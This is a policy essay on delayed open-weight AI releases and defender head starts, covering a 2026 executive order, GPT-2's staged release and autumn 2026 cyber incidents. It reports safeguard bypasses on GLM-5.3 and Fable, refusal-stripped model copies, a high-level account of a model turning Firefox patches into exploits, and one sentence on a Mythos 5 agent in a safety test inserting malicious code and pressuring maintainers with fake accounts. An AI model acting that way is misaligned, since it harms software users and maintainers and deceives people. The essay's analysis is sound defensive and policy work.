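How much a developer loses by delaying a release depends on how it makes money. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold, while Nvidia benefits from any model that creates demand for its chips. Nvidia would therefore probably lose little by publishing one of its own models a month late. A start-up known for having the best downloadable model has more to lose, because its lead may last only weeks. Moonshot lost little from its eleven-day delay with Kimi K3 because it could sell hosted access to everyone in the meantime.

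Suppose two laboratories finish equally capable open-weight models on the same day. Each can publish at once or wait 90 days while defenders work. If both publish at once, count the result as zero for each. The other outcomes depend on four amounts:

- Waiting costs a laboratory c, in delayed income and in computing for defenders.
- If only one laboratory waits, the other gains g by attracting customers.
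- The laboratory that waited alone loses l, on top of c.
- If both wait, defenders get their head start and each laboratory gains s, which covers its reputation, a lower risk of lawsuits and whatever value it places on preventing harm.

| | The rival waits | The rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | s − c | −c − l |
| **Publish** | g | 0 |

Suppose c is $4 million, g and l are each $10 million, and s is $8 million. If both laboratories wait, each gains $4 million. But a laboratory gains $10 million by publishing if its rival waits, and loses $14 million by waiting if its rival publishes. Both therefore publish, although each would have been better off if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever s is more than c but less than c + g.

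If s is 16 instead, waiting is the better choice when the rival waits, since it brings 12 rather than 10. Publishing is still better when the rival publishes. The decision now depends on trust. If a laboratory thinks its rival will wait with probability q, waiting is worthwhile only if

q(s − c) − (1 − q)(c + l) > qg, which means q > (c + l) / (s + l − g).

With these numbers, q has to be above 87.5 per cent, so even laboratories that care a good deal about the harm would have to be quite sure that the others will cooperate.

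They may also disagree about how large s is. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos's weights had accidentally become public. He had expected more attacks, but not a new level of danger. By 30 October he was nervous about this view but still largely held it. A developer that shares it has little reason to wait, even if its rivals promise to.

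### Changing the payoffs

The easiest remedy is a reciprocal commitment in which each laboratory promises to wait as long as the other does, and to publish within a day if the other breaks the promise. Uploading finished weights takes little time, so a laboratory that defects gains a lead of one day instead of 90, which reduces both g and l. The commitment does not restrain a laboratory that has not joined. Members could also argue over whether a new model is equivalent, and competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing on release dates, so it would be better for an independent body to write the terms.

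One possible host is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed in July 2026, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Its stated purpose is to develop open-source tools for cyber defence, so release dates would be a new subject for it. Many of its members had signed the open-weights letter a few days earlier.

A government could instead pay developers that wait, for example by covering the cost of evaluating the model and hosting it for defenders. In the first version of the example, a payment of 7 raises the gain from waiting together to 11, above the 10 from publishing alone. But a laboratory that waits alone still loses 7, so it would wait only if it trusted its rival to wait too. The payment would have to exceed 14 to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. Some of the money would also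 go to developers that had planned to wait anyway.

Evaluation alone does not fix flaws, so the payment should depend on the developer also giving access to people who can fix them. The agreements the US government signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were for testing powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

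Governments could also use their purchasing to reward waiting. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the US government is a significant customer for many leading developers. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that the government contract only with developers of leading language models whose systems are objective and free of ideological bias. A similar rule could require early access for defenders. However, agencies can download open weights for free or pay another company to host them. The rule would therefore work better if agencies bought hosting only for models whose developers had given defenders early access. Banks and other private buyers could ask for the same thing.

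In the example, a legal duty to wait, with a fine above 14, would have the same effect as a payment above 14, without the expense. It works only if it applies to both laboratories. If one is in a country without such a law, the other loses customers while it waits, and defenders still lose their head start. A national law is most useful when a domestic developer is clearly ahead of everyone else, or when other countries have similar laws.

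### The June 2026 executive order

The US government has so far chosen a voluntary scheme. President Trump set it up on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a procedure with these steps:

1. The government runs classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. If the model passes a threshold, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a covered frontier model.
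2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure and promoting secure innovation.

Fenwick points out that the whole delay can be longer than 30 days, because public release usually comes after the partners' early access. The order does not set a length for the partners' period. That length matters more to hospitals, utilities and software makers than the 30 days, because it determines how much time they have for repairs. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

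The order also created a voluntary AI cybersecurity clearinghouse for companies and infrastructure operators, led by the Treasury. It is meant to stop different groups from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. Those are the stages where defenders fell behind in 2026. The clearinghouse could handle flaws found with either closed or open-weight models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters in July that the order "also includes open-source scanning", according to Semafor, but he was referring to checking open-source software for flaws, not testing open-weight models.

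The section on frontier models does not authorise agencies to make developers get a licence or permission before release, so developers can legally decline to take part. A&O Shearman thinks participation may be closer to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That pressure is probably weaker on a small open-weight company with no government contracts, and weaker still on one in China.

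An earlier draft had given the government 90 days. Trump declined to sign that draft less than two weeks before the final order because of concerns that it would stifle innovation, and the cut to 30 days was the only substantive change, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A&O Shearman describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The Record reported that industry leaders had wanted only 14 days.

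The 30 days apply only to the government, and other partners start afterwards, so the change doesn't cut every defender's time. If the government uses its full allowance, a power company in the programme now gets the model up to 60 days sooner than under the draft. Federal agencies lose up to 60 days of exclusive use, though they could presumably keep working while the partners have access. Whether defenders as a whole gained depends on how developers use the 60 days they got back, and developers are free to publish sooner.

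### Open models and the August framework

On 4 August officials showed the resulting framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks, but it did not clearly define those abilities or risks. It excluded open models and stated that nothing in it should restrict them after their release.

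The exclusion fits the administration's wider policy. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Cairncross wants American open models to become a leading choice worldwide. A delay could drive users away. The framework would also have been a poor way to reach Chinese developers, since it relies on their cooperation. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Neither reason explains why an American open-weight developer that wants to take part should be excluded.

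Being left out may hurt open-weight developers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked government-approved. Others thought that companies trying to catch up would benefit from facing fewer obstacles. If the fear of losing customers is justified, open-weight developers have a commercial reason to join, and the government could get some of them to accept a defender window by letting them in.

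Joining would also disrupt a developer's work. During the 30 days, the models would be in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to ready for release, so a developer could not easily fit the review around its remaining work. A start-up with one leading model may have nothing else to work on for that month, whereas a large company can give its staff another model.

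Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials at the same 4 August meeting told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to include these models once they reached frontier-level ability.

That threshold could miss the releases for which defenders most need early access. GLM-5.3, for example, was behind the best closed models but still gave attackers something they could not previously download. Officials would do better to compare a new open-weight model with those that defenders have already prepared for.

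CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September. A coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its publication, and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether officials have since added open models, and outsiders can't easily check while the text is secret. There is good reason to classify the tests, because they could show attackers what to aim for. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on who can join and how long the review lasts, which developers need to know before they can plan a release.

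Congress could replace the arrangement with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, said this work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. An open process would make it easier for small open-weight developers to take part, though a US law would have the same trouble reaching Chinese ones.

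### Which open-weight developers have given early access

The clearest case is Z.ai, which gave partners two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3 and then published the weights, though the partners may have spent much of that time testing the model. Some weeks before 30 October, Lambert wrote that the weights had been out for over a month. This is consistent with the planned release date of 28 August but doesn't confirm the exact day.

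Z.ai did this without any duty under the US framework, so a developer can evidently choose to wait for its own reasons. But Z.ai risked unusually little by waiting, because GLM-5.3's lead in building exploits made it unlikely that a rival would overtake it within two weeks. Z.ai might decide differently if Moonshot had an equivalent model ready to publish.

Moonshot is not known to have given defenders priority while Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted model. British and American government testers published their assessment during that period, but they could have tested the model through the public service, so the assessment is not evidence that they had earlier access. Moonshot may have given the model to some security teams privately before the launch.

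It is unclear whether DeepSeek gave defenders early access to V4, or whether Amazon did so for its open-weight model, Ergo. A company can let a few trusted organisations try a model under a confidentiality agreement, and may have good reasons not to name them, so the lack of a well-known programme is weak evidence that nobody had access. Without naming anyone, developers could settle such questions by stating in each model's release notes whether any defenders had early access, for how long, and whether their job was to test the model or to fix other software.

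### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 is an older case of a staged release that ended with public weights. OpenAI announced the language model on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

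In the meantime OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside researchers. For example, a group at Cornell University studied how convincing people found the model's text, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 per cent of the time, but thought this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

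In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By the definition of a head start used for defender windows, OpenAI's therefore lasted about six months rather than nine.

In February OpenAI had not promised a release date, only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It published the weights anyway, which shows that a developer can wait, consult outsiders and still release. But keeping GPT-2 closed would have earned the company little, because it did not yet sell access to its models. It began selling access in 2020 with its next model, GPT-3, and never published that model's weights. We can also learn little from GPT-2 about the repairs a defender window needs, because there was no software flaw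 to patch. The researchers could study the danger and build detectors, but they could not fully protect people from misleading text.

### When the window should end

A developer today can sell hosted access while it waits to release the weights, so it has more reason to let a delay continue than OpenAI had in 2019. The rule for ending the early-access window should therefore be public before the window opens.

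| Rule | Main advantage | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Everyone can plan for it | A developer that picks a date too early to help and takes the credit |
| Date that depends on a condition | Defenders get the time they need | Anyone who gains from delay and can influence whether the condition is met |
| Fixed date with limited extensions | Allows for a few late repairs | Software makers or developers that treat the extension as part of the normal schedule |

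A fixed release date is the easiest to enforce, because outsiders can see whether the weights are public. Slow software makers cannot postpone it, and small operators without early access can schedule staff around it. But attackers can also plan for it. The larger problem is that the date stays the same even if defenders discover halfway through that an important repair will take three more weeks.

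The developer could deal with that problem by promising to publish once a condition is met, for example when patches exist for 90 per cent of the serious flaws that defenders have reported. But it could then keep selling hosted access for years while saying the condition was not met, or hurry the release by classing fewer flaws as serious. Companies with early access could delay their last few patches to keep an advantage over competitors. An intelligence agency with a say in the matter might prefer that some flaws stay unpatched. Even if everyone is honest, the condition might never be met, because the model keeps finding new flaws.

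A fixed date with limited extensions is the best of these rules for cybersecurity. A reasonable version would be 90 days plus one extension of up to 30. That would be enough for the best-prepared defenders in the earlier timetable, who finished on day 110. To get the extension, a software maker would have to tell the people deciding which repair needs more time, show that the damage could be serious and commit to a date within the 30 days. Saying that many flaws remain should not be enough, because that will always be true.

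Neither the developer nor the companies with early access should decide on extensions alone, since both may gain from delay. A small panel could decide, with members such as an open-source maintainer and someone from a hospital or utility that does not have the model. People waiting for the weights have a reason to question weak requests, while operators who would suffer from an attack have a reason to support well-justified ones. The panel should publish the number and length of the extensions it grants, and name the software involved once that is safe.

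A developer could still reach the agreed date and not publish. Depositing the weights with an independent organisation that must release them that day would make the promise harder to break, but it would add another place they could leak from. A fine or the loss of government contracts for missing the date would avoid that risk. When the window opens, the developer should also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the files that reveals nothing useful about their contents. On release day, anyone could recompute the code to check that the public model is the one defenders had prepared for.

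## Whether the 2026 head start helped

In 2026 some defenders had a strong hacking model for months before attackers could download a comparable one. That makes the year a natural experiment, meaning that researchers did not choose who got the model or when. The experiment is imperfect, partly because the early recipients were unusual from the start. Anthropic picked them because an attack on them would do great damage. The defenders' model, Claude Mythos Preview, was also closed, while the model that ended their head start, GLM-5.3, had open weights. Several other models came out in between.

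### When attackers caught up

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, some of them already for weeks |
| 2 June | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The public, with dual-use cyber work blocked |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights | Anyone |
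| By 23 June | OpenAI strengthens GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
| 14 August | Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 as a hosted model | Any customer |
| 28 August to about 5 September | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone |

Closed models as good as Mythos Preview spread in June, though with restrictions. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat even the newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos on 12 June under a US order prompted by Amazon's warning about a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Glasswing members may therefore have lost some working time in the middle of their head start.

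Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Lambert said they had been out for over a month. The Donweb blog article *GLM-5.3* dates that remark to 6 October, so Z.ai must have published them by about 5 September. That gives the first Glasswing partners a head start of 143 to 151 days.

However, attackers may not have needed the weights, because Z.ai was already selling hosted access to GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. If criminals could do this on Z.ai's service from the first day, the head start lasted only 129 days. A careful criminal might still have waited for the weights, because using a hosted model leaves records with its provider.

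Lambert judges that GLM-5.3 reached the level of ability that caused the alarm about Mythos. The evidence on building exploits supports him. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. But GLM-5.3 looked weaker on Epoch AI's broader cyber index and struggled with long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

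By the time GLM-5.3's weights were released, some defenders had access to a stronger model, Mythos 5. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78.0 on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.3's 54.4. These defenders therefore kept an advantage after the release, which makes it harder to divide the experiment into periods before and after the head start ended.

### Attacking an up-to-date Firefox

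Epoch AI ran the most informative public test of what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks that exploit the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. The attacks targeted the current versions of Firefox, so a user who had installed every available update would still have been vulnerable.

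*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day of each version's release. They told it to look for fixes that the current version lacked, then left it alone. The model had to recognise which changes were security fixes, choose the flaws to attack and work out how to combine them. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

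GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, although Epoch had described it as a security exercise.

Six successes out of six are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks were not independent. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw, unknown to Mozilla, to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. The $1,000 also leaves out most of Epoch's costs. Its work on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including early trials and building a realistic offline test environment. Epoch spent about as much again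 on similar attacks on Google Chrome, which failed. Lambert adds that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

The Firefox result is worrying because Mozilla had already used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of security bugs in April. Either that search missed the second flaw, or the flaw entered the code later. Early access can also briefly increase the danger to users if it speeds up fixes but not the updates that deliver them. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow and recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

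None of this shows whether Firefox would have been easier to attack if Mozilla had never had Mythos Preview. Epoch tested only versions from September and October, and makes no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Black October and after

"Black October" is commentators' name for a run of serious software flaws and security incidents in October 2026. The name lumps together flaws that researchers disclosed, attacks that criminals attempted and harm that people suffered.

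The most important disclosure was php2shell, a pair of decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Researchers found them with the help of AI models, according to *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026). Serious flaws in GitLab, which many companies use to store and build their code, became public the same month. Disclosures are a poor measure of harm, since a defender window is supposed to produce some of them by helping defenders find flaws and fix them.

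Attacks on PHP followed within days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said on 21 October that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. On 26 October it added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. The listing does not identify the tools used. The attackers may have used a model to study the published patch, as Epoch did with Firefox, or written the exploit themselves.

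In another case from October, criminals clearly did use AI. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that affiliates, who carry out attacks with extortion software supplied by others, used AI agents to exploit internet-facing systems and steal data, with a person approving the steps. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations, though some may have kept them out. Attackers were using open-source agents even before GLM-5.3's weights were public. In mid-August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found such agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

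On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights. But the NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, most of the attackers probably did not need a model as strong as Mythos Preview, and they would not have been stopped if defenders had found more zero-days in April.

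Japan's figures show the sharpest change. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate was nearly eight times higher than in the spring, or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The reports cover successful break-ins, but their number does not measure the damage, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can produce many reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. The warning is about targeting, so it is not evidence of widespread damage.

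The harm is harder to connect to any model. International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* (2026) reports that the PHP flaws led to emergency patching and temporary website outages. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, breaches at companies including the password manager 1Password, and a halt to US flights, which was caused by a router upgrade rather than an attack. Lambert warns against reading too much into the Binance loss, because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of being hacked.

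| Evidence | What it measures | Models implicated |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Firefox study | A controlled test with no victims | GLM-5.3, open-weight |
| php2shell | Two flaws disclosed, then attacked | AI helped find the flaws; attackers' tools unclear |
| Ransomware affiliates | About 62 organisations targeted | AI agents; underlying model unclear |
| NCSC report | A rise in attacks | Cheap open models and resold access |
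| Japanese reports | 830 breaches in 16 days | AI suspected in many; models unclear |
| FBI warning | Infrastructure targeted | AI-enabled; models unclear |
| Binance loss | $6.34 billion lost | No established link |

Some of the incidents reported during Black October were not caused by criminals. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Mythos 5, a closed model, tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainers. They refused, and the institute said nobody was harmed. Incidents like this are a good reason for stricter testing, but they are irrelevant to whether Glasswing's head start helped.

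GLM-5.3's part in the autumn attacks remains uncertain. As of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. That is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker who runs the weights privately leaves no record with Z.ai. Z.ai had also released the weights of a smaller model in the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash, in late August. By 4 September, modified versions that no longer refused requests were circulating, according to the blogger jyn in *a year to fix security*.

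### Would an open-weight Mythos have been manageable?

Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April, mainly because of what happened with GLM-5.3. In his post of 6 October, he reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level as Mythos and that there was little public evidence of much change since its release. He also argued that people who warned about open weights had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

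On 30 October, after the PHP disclosure, Lambert revisited the earlier warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert thought both went too far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" because attackers would have unknown flaws in nearly all software. Lambert found this more reasonable, but thought the chaos had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products.

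He largely kept to his view but conceded that he should have defined "fine", and was no longer sure the word suited an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He read reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to fix things. The strain could equally mean that defenders were close to their limit.

Lambert's argument is weakest where it uses the August release to draw conclusions about a release in April. GLM-5.3's weights came out after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview. Someone with Mythos's weights in April would have faced a version of Firefox that still had hundreds of bugs Mozilla was about to fix, and software companies that had only just heard what such a model could do. A calm September is therefore evidence about releasing a model of this strength after a head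 start, but we can't infer from it what would have happened without one.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, Lambert also argued that far fewer people could afford to run such a model than could download its weights. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed that running a model with 8 trillion parameters would take about 100 high-end Nvidia processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. If his guess is right, this is a fair point about Mythos itself. But it became much less reassuring once Z.ai got similar exploit-building ability from a model with 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many, and Epoch could attack a version of Firefox for $1,000.

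A month was also too short a test. CISA confirmed attacks on PHP less than three weeks after Lambert's first post, although that doesn't show that GLM-5.3 was responsible. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe gives a reason to expect slower effects. His concern is that criminals can run agents privately and manage whole teams of them, working on many tasks at once, to break into a network, stay there and spread. Criminal groups would need time to reorganise around such agents, so the damage would build up over months. Saxe also thinks that GLM-5.2 was good enough for this. If he is right, those months should be counted from 16 June rather than the end of August, and a September without disasters is even less informative.

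In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) reports that the unskilled hacker who relied on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 broke into at least 14 companies, and that the two models flagged only ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions. He draws a different lesson from the case, that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and governments should concentrate on securing their systems. This partly supports Lambert, since a criminal who already does well with older models gains less from Mythos. But early access is one way to secure systems before stronger models spread, so Uren's conclusion isn't an argument against it.

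The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3's launch on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lambert also expects an acceleration, but he and Brockman disagree about how much damage it will do and whether it justifies withholding weights. OpenAI sells closed models, so it would gain from a rule against open ones.

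Lambert is probably right that the most alarming warnings in April overstated what would happen, at least up to early December. His claim about an open-weight Mythos remains untested, because nobody released a model that strong before defenders started work.

### Why mild harm is ambiguous

Even if the autumn's harm was milder than the warnings predicted, the head start may have prevented a disaster, or there may have been no disaster to prevent. A simple calculation shows why the total harm can't show which is true.

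Suppose a model can exploit N serious flaws. Defenders fix a fraction f of them before attackers get the model, and attackers then use a fraction a of those that remain. The number of flaws they attack is

N(1 − f)a.

Without the early repairs, attackers would have used Na flaws, so the head start prevented attacks on Nfa of them. The following example uses invented numbers, with N = 1,000 in both cases.

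| | Fraction fixed (f) | Fraction of the rest attacked (a) | Flaws attacked | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head start mattered | 0.8 | 0.10 | 20 | 80 |
| It was mostly unnecessary | 0.2 | 0.025 | 20 | 5 |

An observer who counts only attacks sees 20 in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to measure f and a separately.

There is some evidence on what share of flaws defenders repaired, and it differs greatly between kinds of software. Mozilla repaired its own code quickly. In Anthropic's search of open-source projects, maintainers had patched only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws by 2 November. If attackers have done little damage through the unpatched flaws, repairs cannot be the reason. Attackers may not have found those flaws, or may have had easier ways in, and many of the flaws are probably minor. The head start is a more plausible explanation for mild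 harm at companies that fix and update their own products.

The evidence on a is thinner. Most of the attacks the NCSC described would have failed against good basic security, which suggests that attackers were not yet short of easy targets. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without using it. Skilled attackers presumably could too, and they had not caused a catastrophe. Both points suggest that the head start was less necessary than Anthropic believed, at least for the attackers active in 2026. But a can rise. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence had not sped up as much. If easy targets become scarcer, or private agents let attackers try harder ones with less effort, repairs that prevented nothing in 2026 could still prevent attacks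 later.

Severe harm would be ambiguous as well. If attackers had caused major outages in October, the head start might still have prevented worse ones.

### A comparison that could tell them apart

Lambert asked in April how anyone could independently measure what Glasswing had achieved. The best way would be to compare software whose makers received Mythos Preview early with similar software whose makers did not. The comparison group could come from organisations that asked for access but had to wait until Anthropic opened applications on 6 October. Their interest in access makes them more similar to the early recipients than the average company is.

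For each product, researchers would count the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited from September to December 2026, including only flaws that were already in the code on 28 August. They would then subtract the number for the same months of 2025. The effect of early access is the difference between the two groups' changes:

effect = (early recipients in 2026 − early recipients in 2025) − (others in 2026 − others in 2025).

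Suppose exploited flaws rise from 10 in 2025 to 14 in 2026 among early recipients, and from 10 to 22 among the others. The effect is 4 − 12 = −8, or eight fewer exploited flaws than expected. Subtracting the 2025 figures matters because the makers of popular operating systems attract more attacks than other companies every year, even without early access.

Several things could mislead this comparison:

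- Attackers may move to products outside Glasswing, as one independent researcher did after Glasswing companies became better at finding their own flaws. The early recipients would then look safer partly because others had become less safe.
- Repairs to shared open-source code protect both groups, which would hide some of the benefit.
- Organisations outside Glasswing could use OpenAI's models, so researchers would need to know which models each organisation had and when.
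- Companies with good security teams notice more attacks. An outside record such as CISA's list of exploited flaws would be fairer than the companies' own incident counts.

There were only about 200 early recipients, and most products had few exploited flaws, so the comparison would probably detect only a large effect. Comparing the April members with those admitted in June would add some information, because the April group had access for at least 56 days longer. If early access worked, the April group's products should have done better than the June group's, after allowing for the kinds of company Anthropic chose each time.

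A laboratory test would help to separate f from a. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 against the 7 April and 28 August versions of each product, hiding everything published after each version so that the model couldn't learn from later patches. If the model breaks into the April versions much more often, the repairs substantially reduced its ability to break in. Testing products from both groups would show how much of that reduction came from ordinary maintenance. At Epoch's price of about $1,000 per successful attack on a Firefox version, the test is affordable for a few dozen products, though each would need its own test environment.

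The two kinds of evidence are most useful together:

| | Early recipients suffered fewer attacks than similar organisations | Both groups suffered about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Their April versions were much easier to attack than their August ones** | The head start probably worked | The repairs were real, but attackers were not using those flaws |
| **Their April and August versions were about equally easy to attack** | The groups probably differed in some other way | The head start achieved little |

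The second result in the top row would mean that the head start had not been needed so far, though it might be needed later. Researchers would need to know when each organisation first used Mythos Preview to interpret any of these results. Anthropic has those dates and could share them with researchers in confidence.

An open-weight developer could make the next comparison much more reliable. If more qualified defenders apply than it can support, it could admit the most critical ones directly and choose among the rest by lottery. The lottery's winners and losers would then differ mainly by chance, and both groups would get the weights on the same day.
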